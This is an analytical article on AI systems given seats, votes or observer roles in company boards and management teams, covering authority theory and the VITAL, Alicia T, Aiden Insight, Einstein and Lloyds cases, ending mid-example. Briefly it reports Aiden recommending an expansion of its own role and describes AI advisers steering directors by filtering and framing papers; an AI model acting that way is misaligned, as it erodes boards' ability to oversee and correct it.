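# AI systems as executives and board members: what the roles do, who answers for them, and how firms can limit them

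## What it means for software to hold authority in a firm

Managers have long used software to inform their decisions, but since 2014 a few companies have announced that an AI system sits on their board, votes in a management team or serves as chief executive. *Bots in the boardroom*, a Fortune article (Birchall, 2026), quotes Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers, who knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote but calls this "very uncommon". AI tools with no title are more common. They summarise board papers, help plan agendas and answer directors' questions.

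An AI system's title is a poor guide to its influence. In 2016 the Nordic IT company Tieto gave a system called Alicia T the capacity to vote in a unit's leadership team, but also described it as a basic construction, according to FinTech Futures' *Alicia key to Tieto's AI leadership team*. A system like that could vote at every meeting and decide nothing, because a vote affects the outcome only when it is pivotal, meaning that the result would have been different without it. A tool with no title, seat or vote may still have a lot of influence. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. If a split board adopts whatever the tool recommends, the tool's output determines the decision.

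Sorting out such cases requires some terms from the economics of organisations. The first is the decision right, the recognised power to make, approve or block a given kind of decision in a firm.

### How decision rights pass down a company

In a large company the shareholders own the business but do not run it. According to *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), shareholders generally keep a vote on board members, the choice of auditor, mergers and new issues of stock, and leave the rest to the board. The board passes most of the running of the company to managers, but keeps the right to approve and monitor major policies and to hire, fire and set the pay of top managers.

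A director is a member of that board. An officer is a senior executive, such as the chief executive, whom the board appoints to manage the company. One person can be both. Directors and officers owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. Management teams work alongside and below the officers. One team works with the chief executive, and each division or unit has similar teams.

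A board's vote is more binding than a vote by a unit's management team. When directors vote, the majority's decision is the company's decision, and only the shareholders can overrule it, and only on a few matters. A management team has only the power that someone higher up has delegated to it. The head of the unit may promise to follow the majority, but the head's own boss can still reverse the result, change the team or abolish it.

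Alicia T had a vote on the management team of Tieto's data-driven businesses unit. Tieto's strategy announcement of March 2016, before Alicia T joined, placed that unit within one of four service lines and described a group Leadership Team made up of named people (Tieto, 2016). Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed the AI system SKAI to its board as a voting member in 2025, though the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law.

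### Four levels of authority for software

A firm can give software authority at roughly four levels.

- *It advises.* The software produces an analysis or a recommendation and people do the rest. A finance chief asks a chatbot to summarise a long takeover proposal and list its weak points.
- *It attends as an observer.* The software receives the papers, follows the discussion and may speak, but has no vote. At a monthly sales meeting, a system points out that the forecast on the screen does not match last quarter's orders.
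- *It votes.* The group counts the software's choice alongside the human ones. A lending committee consists of two loan officers and a credit-scoring system, and two votes out of three approve a loan.
- *It acts within a delegated limit.* The software does things without asking first, up to a boundary that people have set. A café's stock system reorders coffee beans whenever they run low, up to £500 an order.

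These levels rank systems by formal power, which is not a measure of their importance. The café's system commits money without anyone checking, but its decisions have minor consequences. The chatbot that advises on the takeover commits the firm to nothing, but it may sway the largest decision of the year. The software on the lending committee affects the outcome only when the two humans disagree, and then its vote decides the loan.

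Owners have long given managers discretion because fixed rules can lead to bad decisions. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price, who would miss the saving if the market fell. A rule to buy at the lowest price can also fail, because the cheapest supplier may have shoddy goods or trouble with its workforce. Fagan argues that discretion loses value wherever the relevant factors are computable, since the owners can then have a machine apply the rule continuously. That would favour software first in narrow, repetitive decisions such as the coffee order, and last in decisions where nobody can list the relevant factors in advance.

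Researchers on AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as ordering or paying) use a different scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the human user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs everything. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent needs permission in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor. The observer here is the human, whereas on a board the software is the observer. The scale has no level for holding a seat or a vote because it measures how far an agent runs without its user, not its rights in a group. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels to sort agents by risk, traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea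 equipment.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and this applies in the boardroom too. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run alone all day on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator can't do much, even if it works unsupervised for weeks. A firm therefore has to choose which tools the software can use and how often a human must approve its actions, and a better model doesn't change either by itself. The firm can revise these choices over time. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that keeps adjusting an AI system's delegated authority as evidence about the system comes in.

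### Proposing a decision and approving it

The four levels don't specify which part of a decision the software takes on. Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: generating a proposal (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring how they went and handing out rewards (monitoring). The same people usually propose and carry out, so Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as *decision management*. Ratification and monitoring make up *decision control*. If a logistics manager proposes a warehouse and then builds it, the board should approve the plan and later check what it cost.

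Fama and Jensen base the split on who loses money from a bad decision. The owner of a small firm can safely do all four steps because the owner bears the loss. Managers of a large company, however, spend other people's money. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that such organisations survive by making sure that no individual has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. Bookkeepers follow a simple version of the rule when they keep the person who sends out the bills from handling incoming payments.

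Software bears none of the losses, so the argument applies to it at least as strongly as to a salaried manager. Advice counts as initiation, and a board vote counts as a share in ratification. The delegated limit is harder to classify because the café's system both proposes and carries out each order, and the owner has in effect approved all of them in advance by setting the £500 ceiling. The only remaining control on individual orders is for someone to monitor them.

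A shared tool can also blur the line without anyone intending it. Birchall notes that executives and directors at Lloyds Banking Group reportedly both use an AI agent for planning agendas and for analysis before high-level meetings. Executives mostly propose decisions and directors mostly approve them, so if both groups rely on the same analysis, directors are likely to repeat an error in a proposal when they check it.

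### Formal and real authority

Fama and Jensen describe who has the right to approve, but they say less about what happens when approvers know less than the people making the proposals. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) addresses that problem. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In its example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects that come up from the divisions.

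Their model has a boss, who holds the formal power, and a subordinate who looks into possible projects and recommends one; call the subordinate the adviser. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*. The adviser learns it with probability *e*. An informed boss picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser thinks. An uninformed boss with an informed adviser accepts the recommendation. If neither knows anything, nothing goes ahead. The adviser therefore effectively decides with probability

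(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Take a busy boss with *E* = 0.2 and a diligent adviser with *e* = 0.9. The adviser effectively decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, with no vote at all. The share depends heavily on how well informed the boss is, as the figures for the same adviser show:

| Boss's chance of being informed | Boss decides | Adviser effectively decides | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
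| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 18% | 2% |

If the firm also gives the adviser formal power, the boss can no longer overrule it. The adviser then decides whenever it is informed, which is 90% of the time, up from 72% without formal power. In the additional 18% of cases, both are informed, so the outcome changes only if they disagree. If they disagree half the time, the transfer changes nine decisions in a hundred. A single vote among several would presumably change fewer.

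The calculation holds both probabilities fixed, but in the model each affects the other. The more often the adviser is informed, and the closer its aims are to the boss's, the less the boss gains by investigating for herself. When their aims coincide half the time, raising *e* from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the value of a little extra checking by almost 40%. So a good adviser gains real authority both by knowing more and by giving the boss less reason to investigate. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because the boss in the model makes no mistake by checking less. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also increase the adviser's real authority. They remark that company directors usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report if they get involved only once the documents arrive.

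The 72% figure depends on assumptions, some of which fit software badly. In the model, each side learns either everything or nothing, and its chance of learning is independent of the other's. An uninformed boss must also prefer the adviser's proposal both to picking a project blind and to doing nothing. This holds in the model because some projects are assumed to be bad enough to make a blind pick unwise, and the adviser's favourite is assumed to be worth something to the boss on average. Relaxing this last condition gives formal authority some force again. If one of the serious options would lose money, an uninformed boss can refuse to sign until the adviser produces evidence that rules it out.

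The assumption of independence is doubtful in a boardroom, because a director whose knowledge of a proposal comes from an AI summary has not learned about it separately from the adviser. In the extreme case, *E* is effectively zero and the adviser's share rises to the full 90%. Park (2026) makes a similar point without the numbers in *Behavioural feasible set*, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

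An adviser's aims may also differ from the firm's. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate cares about a career and private benefits, and works harder when the boss is less likely to interfere. Nobody needs to motivate a chatbot in that way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) grants that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but warns that misaligned behaviour can still appear. Park traces the divergence to the vendor, whose training gives a model its leanings before any customer uses it. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after that training, using 20 two-option decision scenarios, and found the trained version much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to. In ranking tasks, the training also changed which stakeholders the model put first. A company using a commercial model can rewrite its prompts but cannot undo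 the training, and its managers remain responsible for the decisions.

### Three questions for any case

Formal power, actual control and responsibility can each belong to a different party. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a study of when AI replaces people in organisations, the effect on authority depends on who can evaluate the outputs, recognise exceptions and bear responsibility. A company that announces an AI director or executive faces the same three questions.

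The software's formal authority is set by the charter, the board's resolutions, the team's rules or the spending limit. A press release is weak evidence of any of these.

Real authority is hard to measure, even among people. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule a subordinate, with a correction for proposals the subordinate never makes because they would be rejected. An equivalent record for software would include its recommendations or votes, the final decisions, and what the humans thought before they saw its answer. Without those earlier views, agreement between the board and the software could mean either that the software persuaded the board or that it made no difference.

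McEnteggart, quoted in Birchall, says a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law", so a person or a company has to answer for the result. Aghion and Tirole, writing about human subordinates, cite the usual legal view that a superior who can step in should also be liable when the subordinate cannot pay for the damage. Software has no money to pay damages, so on that view whoever held the formal power would be liable, including a boss who made only one decision in five.

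## The first announced votes: VITAL in 2014 and Alicia T in 2016

The best-known early cases of software with a vote are VITAL, which the Hong Kong venture capital fund Deep Knowledge Ventures named to its board in May 2014, and Alicia T, which Tieto added to the leadership team of one business unit in October 2016. No published record shows that a vote by either program changed a decision. VITAL does seem to have had a veto over new investments, a stronger power than the equal vote that headlines reported.

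### What Deep Knowledge Ventures announced

Deep Knowledge Ventures invested in companies working on age-related disease and regenerative medicine (the repair or replacement of damaged tissue). VITAL stands for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences. The fund's press release, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (GlobeNewswire, 2014), described it as a machine learning program that analysed databases of life-science companies to predict successful investments. Aging Analytics, a British research agency, acquired the software in March 2014 and licensed it to the fund on 5 May, eight days before the announcement. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the fund's senior partner, wanted a tool to automate much of the due diligence, the checks an investor makes before investing in a company.

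The program scanned a company's financing, clinical trials, intellectual property and previous funding rounds, according to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*. The first version covered only regenerative medicine and grouped companies by technology, target illness and place in the industry. It also included suppliers of equipment or cell lines, which Aging Analytics pitched as a more conservative way to invest in a risky sector.

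The fund linked two investments to VITAL. InSilico Medicine, in Baltimore, developed computer methods for finding drugs, and Pathway Pharmaceuticals, in Hong Kong, had software for matching cancer treatments to individual patients. Charles Groome of the fund told Business Insider that VITAL had helped approve both. These investments are weak evidence of VITAL's judgement because the two companies were partners with each other, and the press release includes neither VITAL's scores nor what the fund's human partners thought before seeing them. The fund might have made both investments without VITAL.

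### From an equal vote to a veto

The announced vote covered only investment decisions. The following day, the newsletter Things That Caught My Attention pointed out in *Episode Eighty One* (2014) that helping to choose investments is very different from being a director, and concluded that VITAL was "voting" only in an advisory capacity.

Kaminskiy gave a similar explanation in an interview with the news site Betabeat, which appears in Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member*. He said that investors would discuss VITAL's analysis before deciding. The fund called VITAL an equal member because its analysis would probably count as the most important opinion. Asked whether several humans and one computer would sit around a table, he replied, "No, don't take it literally."

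Three years later Kaminskiy described the role differently in a Nikkei Asian Review interview, available in Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. He said the fund treated VITAL as a board member "with observer status", but the board had agreed not to invest without VITAL's corroboration. *Learning to love the bot*, a Fortune article by Kahn (2019), reports that Kaminskiy described VITAL as mostly a veto mechanism. The fund did not invest if the program found red flags.

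VITAL had more power than a voting member, although an observer normally has less. Business Insider counted it as the sixth member of the board. The table shows what VITAL could have done to a deal it opposed if the five humans had one vote each, a deal needed a simple majority and a tie meant no deal.

| Humans in favour, out of five | VITAL has an equal vote and votes no | VITAL has a veto and uses it |
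|---|---|---|
| 5 | Deal passes, 5–1 | Deal fails |
| 4 | Deal passes, 4–2 | Deal fails |
| 3 | Deal fails, 3–3 | Deal fails |
| 2 or fewer | Deal fails | Deal fails |

With an equal vote, VITAL would have decided the outcome only when the five humans split three to two in favour of a deal. With a veto, it could have blocked a deal that all five wanted. Neither power would have let it push through a deal that most of the humans opposed.

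The veto also bears on the best-known criticism of the appointment. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, called the algorithm's vote "a gimmick", no different from a suggestion on which the board then votes. Klee's *This algorithm now sits on a venture capital firm's board of directors* repeats the remark from the BBC. Sharkey was right about any arrangement in which the directors could ignore the program's answer. The rule that Kaminskiy later described barred them from doing so, but it was only an agreement among the directors, who could drop it whenever they liked.

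The appointment had no legal effect, and VITAL never became a director under Hong Kong law. *Robots in the Boardroom*, by the company law professor Möslein, calls it a "(quasi) appointment". At first, VITAL did not have an equal vote on all of the fund's financial decisions.

### Whether the veto helped, and when it ended

Kaminskiy told the Nikkei that the fund would have gone under without VITAL, because it would have put money into "overhyped projects". The claim comes only from the fund and is hard to test. Around 96% of drugs fail to get through clinical trials, according to the Nikkei article. If investments fail at anything like that rate, a program that rejected every proposal would be right about 96% of the time but useless to a fund that has to invest in something. A better test would compare the companies VITAL let through with the ones the partners would have picked without it.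 That would require a list of accepted and rejected companies with their later results, which the fund's interviews and announcements don't include.

Another part of the interview is easier to believe, because Kaminskiy effectively admits that the original plan did not work. According to the 2014 announcement, the software would predict successes, but he said in 2017 that the firm had been unable to find the patterns that made a company likely to succeed. He said that by analysing thousands of companies it had found some parameters that predicted failure well, and that it had come to use more than 50 parameters to assess risk. A tool that can recognise only likely failures is useful for vetoing investments but for little else.

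Kaminskiy also credited VITAL with leading the fund to invest only in longevity companies, after the program showed a higher chance of success there than in most of biotechnology. The fund already described itself in 2014 as a specialist in age-related disease, so VITAL may have mostly strengthened an existing preference.

Kahn reports that by September 2019 the fund had shifted its focus and no longer used the algorithm, but gives no date for the change. Others still described VITAL as active that year. In March Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, told a conference that VITAL was "still on the board" and that a successor, Vital 2.0, was on the way, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*. At the end of August, Landenberger (2019) wrote in *At the crossroads of people and technology* that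 the fund said VITAL made better decisions than its human colleagues. Either the fund dropped VITAL that summer or, more likely, people were repeating the 2017 interview, in which Kaminskiy had promised Vital 2.0 for later that year.

### Alicia T's place at Tieto

Tieto, a listed Finnish IT company, was much larger than the Hong Kong fund but gave its software a much smaller role. In July 2016 it created its data-driven businesses unit to help Nordic organisations develop services based on data. Three months later it made Alicia T a "full-fledged member" of the unit's leadership team with "the capacity to cast votes", according to the press release reproduced in Electronic Specifier's *AI appointed to the leadership of data-driven businesses unit*. Finextra's *Tieto appoints bot to leadership team* reports that the votes would concern business direction. Tieto did not specify in the announcement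 which questions the team put to a vote or whether the head of the unit, Ari Järvelä, could overrule the result.

Alicia T was never on Tieto's board of directors, though some accounts say it was. The headline of a machine-translated Norwegian news item, *One of the Nordic region's largest IT-companies take the robot* (2016), says the robot is joining the management team, but the first sentence says the board of directors, which may be a translation error. Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023), a post on company law, lists Tieto among companies that "de facto" appointed AI systems to their boards. *Is There Room on Your Board for AI?* (2018), by the Finnish law firm Castrén & Snellman, more carefully describes Alicia T as support for the decisions of a unit's management team. It adds that an AI application cannot be a full board member in Finland, where the law assumes that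 directors are human.

Järvelä hoped that Alicia T would help the team find information and make decisions based on data "that humans don't necessarily think of". Taneli Tikka, who ran the unit's innovation work, wanted to study how a team of humans and a robot makes decisions. Tieto was also using Alicia T to test conversational technology like that in Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana, which it expected business software to adopt eventually.

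The unit's developers built Alicia T on top of an existing machine-to-machine robotics system, in which devices exchange data without a person in between. Team members could ask it questions "about anything", but Tieto called it a basic construction that would develop further in form and in the data it could handle. *Nordic companies put an AI in the lead* (2016), a report from the Swedish business magazine Veckans Affärer that survives in machine translation, described Alicia T as an adviser with a vote. It also suggested that voice recognition might later let Alicia T take part in management discussions, which would mean that it received its vote before it could follow the discussions it was voting on.

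The same Swedish report mentions a system that the Japanese company Hitachi had put in charge of warehouse management a year earlier, which improved efficiency by 8%. Hitachi could use that figure to judge how well the system did its narrow task, but Tieto named no measure of whether Alicia T was a good member of the team.

### What became of Alicia T

Searches in English, Finnish and Swedish found no recorded vote by Alicia T, no decision that it changed and no date on which Tieto retired it. The company's annual reports may contain more. Its press releases from early 2018 describe the unit turning to other AI work. In February Tieto (2018) hired the AI scientist Christian Guttmann, and Järvelä spoke of building AI services for customers and for society. In March Tieto (2018) announced that Tikka was leaving to run Vake, a development company owned by the Finnish state. Järvelä praised Tikka's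 part in the company's "thought leadership" and did not mention Alicia T. The omission is weak evidence that the experiment was not a success, since farewell notices are short, but the announcement would have been a natural place to mention a successful experiment that Tikka had helped to lead.

Alicia T still appears in lists of working systems because Tieto seems never to have announced an end to its role. Romanova (2025) calls it "a top manager" in the doctoral dissertation *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods*, and counts Tieto among the companies putting autonomous AI management into practice. For Deep Knowledge Ventures, Romanova names a different system, Spock, as the current one. Counts of AI executives based on such lists will be too high, because companies publicise the appointments but not the departures.

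### What the votes could have rested on

The press release called VITAL a machine learning program, which would mean it learned its own rules from past cases with known outcomes. But Andrew Garazha, an analyst at Aging Analytics, acknowledged in the same release that data on funding rounds, patents and trial results were not always available. The programmers used fuzzy logic to handle the gaps. Groome told Business Insider that VITAL was "not what you'd call AI at this stage".

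Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. In a made-up example, a company's patents count as "strong" to degree 0.9 and its trial evidence to degree 0.4. A programmer writes a rule that a company is promising if its patents *and* its trial evidence are strong. The usual way to compute "and" is to take the lower value, so this company is promising to degree 0.4. If the fund's cut-off is 0.5, the program's answer is no.

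A rule like this can work with few past cases, because people supply the knowledge that the data lack. Its answers are also stable, and a partner can trace a rejection to the weak trial evidence. The drawback is that the result depends on the rule and cut-off that people chose. If they had set the cut-off at 0.3, the same company would have passed. To that extent, the programmers decide the program's vote in advance, without knowing about the particular deal.

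Tieto published less about how Alicia T worked, but the comparison with Siri and Cortana gives an idea of what was available. Assistants of that period mostly matched a question to a request that developers had prepared for, then looked up the answer or filled in a template. Such a system could report last quarter's sales in Sweden, but it could not say whether the unit should expand into Norway unless a developer had prepared an answer. The press release does not explain how Alicia T got from answering questions to casting a vote. A formula could have produced the vote, or a rule that a developer wrote for each occasion, and in either case a human would already have done most of the deciding.

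A language model in 2026 can read the same full set of board papers as the human members, set out the arguments on both sides in plain language and respond to objections. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* describes directors using AI tools to analyse company disclosures and market information, and to search years of old board papers for inconsistencies or risks people have overlooked. Unlike VITAL, which could not handle questions outside its scoring scheme, a language model will give a reasoned answer to almost anything.

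That doesn't make its vote reliable. The same model may give different recommendations if the prompt is reworded, which would not happen with a fixed scoring rule, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. Brian Uzzi of Northwestern University also told Kahn in 2019 that companies make too few big strategic decisions to train an algorithm on them. Language models avoid this shortage by learning from a vast amount of other text, so they can discuss a merger fluently. But a company still has only a handful of its own past cases for testing whether a model is good at choosing mergers.

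### Publicity stunts or honest experiments

Plenty of evidence indicates that VITAL's appointment was meant to attract attention. Groome told Business Insider that the aim was "to draw attention", apparently to the plan to develop VITAL into an independent decision-maker (the printed quotation is slightly garbled). Aging Analytics hoped to license the software to other funds and planned to release a free guide for investors nine days after the announcement. An undated femtech.health profile, *Dmitry Kaminskiy*, lists Kaminskiy as the founder of Aging Analytics Agency. If that was already true in 2014, Kaminskiy was both the satisfied customer in the press release and the seller. The Nikkei interview also suggests this, since it credits VITAL to the fund's own team and mentions no outside supplier.

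The early coverage was also less independent than it looked. *Things That Caught My Attention* reported that the press release on Aging Analytics' website cited Business Insider, which cited Betabeat, which cited the press release.

The best argument on the other side is that the veto protected investors from their own enthusiasm. Kaminskiy wanted to stop the fund from relying on intuition and personal contact with founders, according to Kahn. A charming founder can win over a whole room of investors, but under the veto no deal could go ahead without a positive result from the program. The rule would be worth having even if the program were crude, as long as it caught some bad deals and let enough good ones through. Many hedge funds and investment banks had started using AI for risk analysis much earlier, without public announcements, according to the Nikkei article. Only the board seat was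 new. VITAL was probably a real screening tool with a misleading title, though the only evidence that it ever stopped a deal comes from a man with an interest in its reputation.

Tieto has a better claim to honesty about its software, since it admitted in its own press release how basic Alicia T was. It also had commercial reasons for the announcement, because the unit sold data-driven services and being the first Nordic company with an AI in a leadership team was good advertising. The experiment may still have been sincere, but Tieto seems never to have published any results, and that counts against it. Tikka's question about how humans and a robot decide together was a good one, and a small team could have studied it with little effort by recording how often the managers changed their minds after hearing Alicia T's choice. Even a finding that they never did would have been useful to the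 companies that came later.

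## Advice without a vote: Aiden Insight and AI tools in boardrooms

Aiden Insight is the best-known AI system to attend board meetings without a vote. International Holding Company (IHC) of Abu Dhabi, the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, made it a board observer in 2024. Nearly everything known about Aiden comes from IHC, and none of it shows that the software changed a board decision. Most directors who use AI do so without announcing it, usually to prepare for meetings, and company secretaries often don't know whether directors are using it.

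### What goes into Aiden and what comes out

When IHC (2024) announced the appointment that February, it said Aiden would analyse decades of business data along with market trends and economic indicators. Aiden would assess risks, support strategic planning, track innovation and monitor ethics and compliance. G42, an Emirati AI company, was developing the software with Microsoft.

Aiden first attended a board meeting on 6 May 2024. Finance Middle East's *AI board observers can boost investor confidence through data-driven decisions* describes a fairly standard business-data system. Pipelines copy figures from different company systems, convert them to a common format and store them together. Machine-learning models look for patterns and make forecasts, and language and speech software presents the results. Peter Abraam, IHC's strategy chief, acknowledged that large language models can pick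 up biases from their training data and said IHC handled this with audits and human oversight.

By November 2024 Aiden had a different developer. Reddy (2024), in *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC*, says the Abu Dhabi company Aleria developed Aiden entirely in the UAE. A system announced with Microsoft is unlikely to have been developed entirely in the UAE, so Aleria probably replaced the original software and IHC kept the name. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* calls the G42 version an early pilot.

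In February 2025 IHC (2025) said Aiden was also "executing strategic tasks", which is more than an observer normally does. IHC did not name the tasks, so they may have been as simple as producing reports. The same month IHC described a dashboard that combines data from all of its more than 1,200 subsidiaries. Aiden Insight 2.0 followed on 8 May, according to Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025). It added a live news feed and AskIHC, a tool that gives directors "pre-analyzed" figures on demand. A director can therefore study the dashboard before a meeting and ask the software questions during it.

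IHC tied the launch to the board meeting on its first-quarter results, which showed revenue up 41.1% to AED 27.2 billion ($7.4 billion). According to IHC, Aiden recommended better tax planning, more focus on information technology and AI, disciplined capital allocation, and close monitoring of the group's exposure to technology and energy markets. It also recommended using Aleria's software to integrate its own insights across IHC's governance. A board should treat that last recommendation with caution because it would expand Aiden's own role.

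### Why IHC's account is weak evidence

Most of these recommendations would suit almost any conglomerate. The list that IHC (2024) published after its third-quarter meeting the previous November was more specific. It included a task force to collect unpaid bills, better documentation of transactions, and refinancing to cut the cost of debt. The task force is the easiest to check, because a company's accounts show how much its customers owe. But even a sharp fall in unpaid bills would not prove that the board acted because of Aiden, since finance directors also suggest such measures.

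The November list also included going ahead with buying AED 1.8 billion of IHC's own shares, part of an AED 5 billion (about $1.4 billion) buyback. Reddy reports that when the newspaper Aletihad asked whether Aiden had suggested the buyback, IHC replied that the board had initiated it and that Aiden "supported the decision, recognising the board's rationale". So at least one of the published recommendations endorsed a plan the board already had. Aiden's endorsement is informative only if it sometimes withholds it, and IHC's announcements include no case in which Aiden opposed the board.

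IHC told Reddy that Aiden had found a pattern in financial data that led to a "significant cost-saving opportunity" human analysts had not readily seen. This is plausible, since software can compare the accounts of 1,200 subsidiaries far faster than people can, but IHC did not give the amount or name the business. Its chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, has also said that executives implemented Aiden's recommendations, but he did not say which ones.

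The first-quarter results that IHC (2025) published two days before the launch of Aiden 2.0 don't mention Aiden. They list the group's large decisions, including the $2.3 billion purchase of a stake in a Greek hospital company, but IHC's announcement about Aiden doesn't link the software to any of them. Results statements seldom credit advisers, so the omission is weak evidence that Aiden played no part in these decisions.

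Outside reporting mainly adds that G42 and IHC both belong to a $1.5 trillion empire controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, according to Elbahrawy (2024), in *UAE's biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft*. The sheikh also chairs IHC. Aleria does not look independent either, since a press release, Digital Journal's *Aleria* (2025), describes its platform as "developed within the IHC ecosystem". Aleria sells similar advisers to other companies, so when IHC praises Aiden, it is also advertising a product from a company with ties to it.

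### Einstein at Salesforce

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, was using an AI adviser in executive meetings by 2017. He told investors that 20 or 30 executives reported on their regions and products every Monday, and that he then asked a program called Einstein Guidance for its assessment. It forecast the quarter's results, showed where the company was strong or weak, and sometimes identified an executive who needed attention. Business Insider's *How Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff uses artificial intelligence to end internal politics* casts doubt on whether the program followed the conversation. Einstein was designed to work from data stored in Salesforce's own applications.

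At Davos in January 2018, Benioff said that after a European executive presented a forecast, Einstein predicted that the executive would miss the target (Meyer 2018, *An AI Bot Named Einstein Critiques Salesforce Execs Every Week*). According to IBTimes UK, the program then gave reasons for its prediction, and Benioff found the analysis useful. Neither account reports whether the executive missed the target.

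Benioff valued Einstein because his managers told him what they wanted him to believe, but he went too far in saying the software had "no bias". Salespeople enter much of the data in a sales system, and a manager who wants to look good can enter optimistic figures. Still, Einstein's job suited software better than Aiden's does. Benioff could learn how far to trust Einstein's sales forecasts because each proved right or wrong within three months, but nobody can score advice like "maintain capital discipline" in that way.

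### The Lloyds trial and other private uses

*The Times* reported in April 2026 that Lloyds Banking Group was using an AI board agent, which the bank calls a trial. Nicola Putland, its corporate governance director, told Retail Banker International that the bank wanted faster analysis and "a broader range of perspectives" when preparing for discussions. So far the agent mainly helps executives prepare for meetings. It has access to confidential papers within a controlled environment, according to Quinn in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*.

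The supplier is Board Intelligence, a London company that sells software and advice to boards. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, calls the current version "step one" and expects that a later one could almost interrupt directors to disagree or to warn them of a trap. But Begg, who would profit from a bigger role for the product, told Retail Banker International that giving it a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

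Other boards use AI to generate opposing arguments. Birchall reports that a director at a company that makes many acquisitions has AI argue against every deal. A chief executive elsewhere has it play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys a stake and campaigns for changes. Some executives rehearse difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues. These examples come from Brian Stafford, whose company Diligent sells board software, and he doesn't name the firms. Some boards reportedly go further and use AI to break deadlocks.

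### How many boards use AI

Survey estimates of how many directors use AI vary widely. The highest figure comes from Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, a survey run with Diligent's research institute. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) found about half as much use. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), produced with the Society for Corporate Governance, surveyed mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers.

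| Survey | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% had used generative AI for board work in the past six months |
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies | 40% use AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier |
| Deloitte | Governance staff at 73 public companies | 71% did not know whether directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months |

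With 104 respondents, the margin of error on the 82% is about seven points, so chance doesn't explain the gap with PwC. The different wording of the survey questions probably explains more of it. A director who once asked a chatbot to explain a technical term has used AI for board work, but might not call that using it for oversight. A survey about AI may also attract directors who are interested in AI.

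Deloitte's figure is the most informative, because company secretaries organise board meetings and circulate the papers. If they don't know whether directors use AI, the other directors may not know either. In the same survey, 47% of public companies did not expressly support the use of AI in board work, 51% had no board policy on it, and only 8% expected a human to check the output. In Corporate Board Member's survey, about 30% of directors had used AI to summarise board papers or meeting materials.

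Board Intelligence surveyed 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East, at organisations with revenues above £50 million. Of these, 49% said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. Chandler (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, adds that 34% had discussed the matter without proposing changes and 15% had left it to management. Chandler describes the 49% as having reached "the implementation stage", but boards reviewing this question may not have handed any decisions to AI.

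The survey's threshold for "discussed" also seems low. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026), the sponsor's own account, reports that 98% of directors said their boards were discussing quantum computing in some form. The sponsor, Board Intelligence, sells AI software to boards and benefits if directors believe other boards are already considering it.

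### How an adviser steers a meeting

An AI adviser without a vote can still affect a decision by filtering what directors read. Board Intelligence (2025) advertises a tool that "surfaces what matters" in long sets of board papers, which also means leaving out whatever the tool ranks as unimportant. At IHC no director could read the accounts of 1,200 subsidiaries, so whatever the dashboard omits is unlikely to come up. The International Bar Association points out that boards depend on managers for their information. Directors can reduce that dependence by using AI to study outside sources, but not by using it only to summarise management's papers.

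Framing the options is a second way to steer. If a summary presents an acquisition as a choice between buying now and buying later, directors may never discuss building the same business themselves. The order of votes can matter as well. Suppose three directors are choosing between expanding, finding a partner and waiting, and they vote on two options at a time:

- The first director prefers expanding, then a partner, then waiting.
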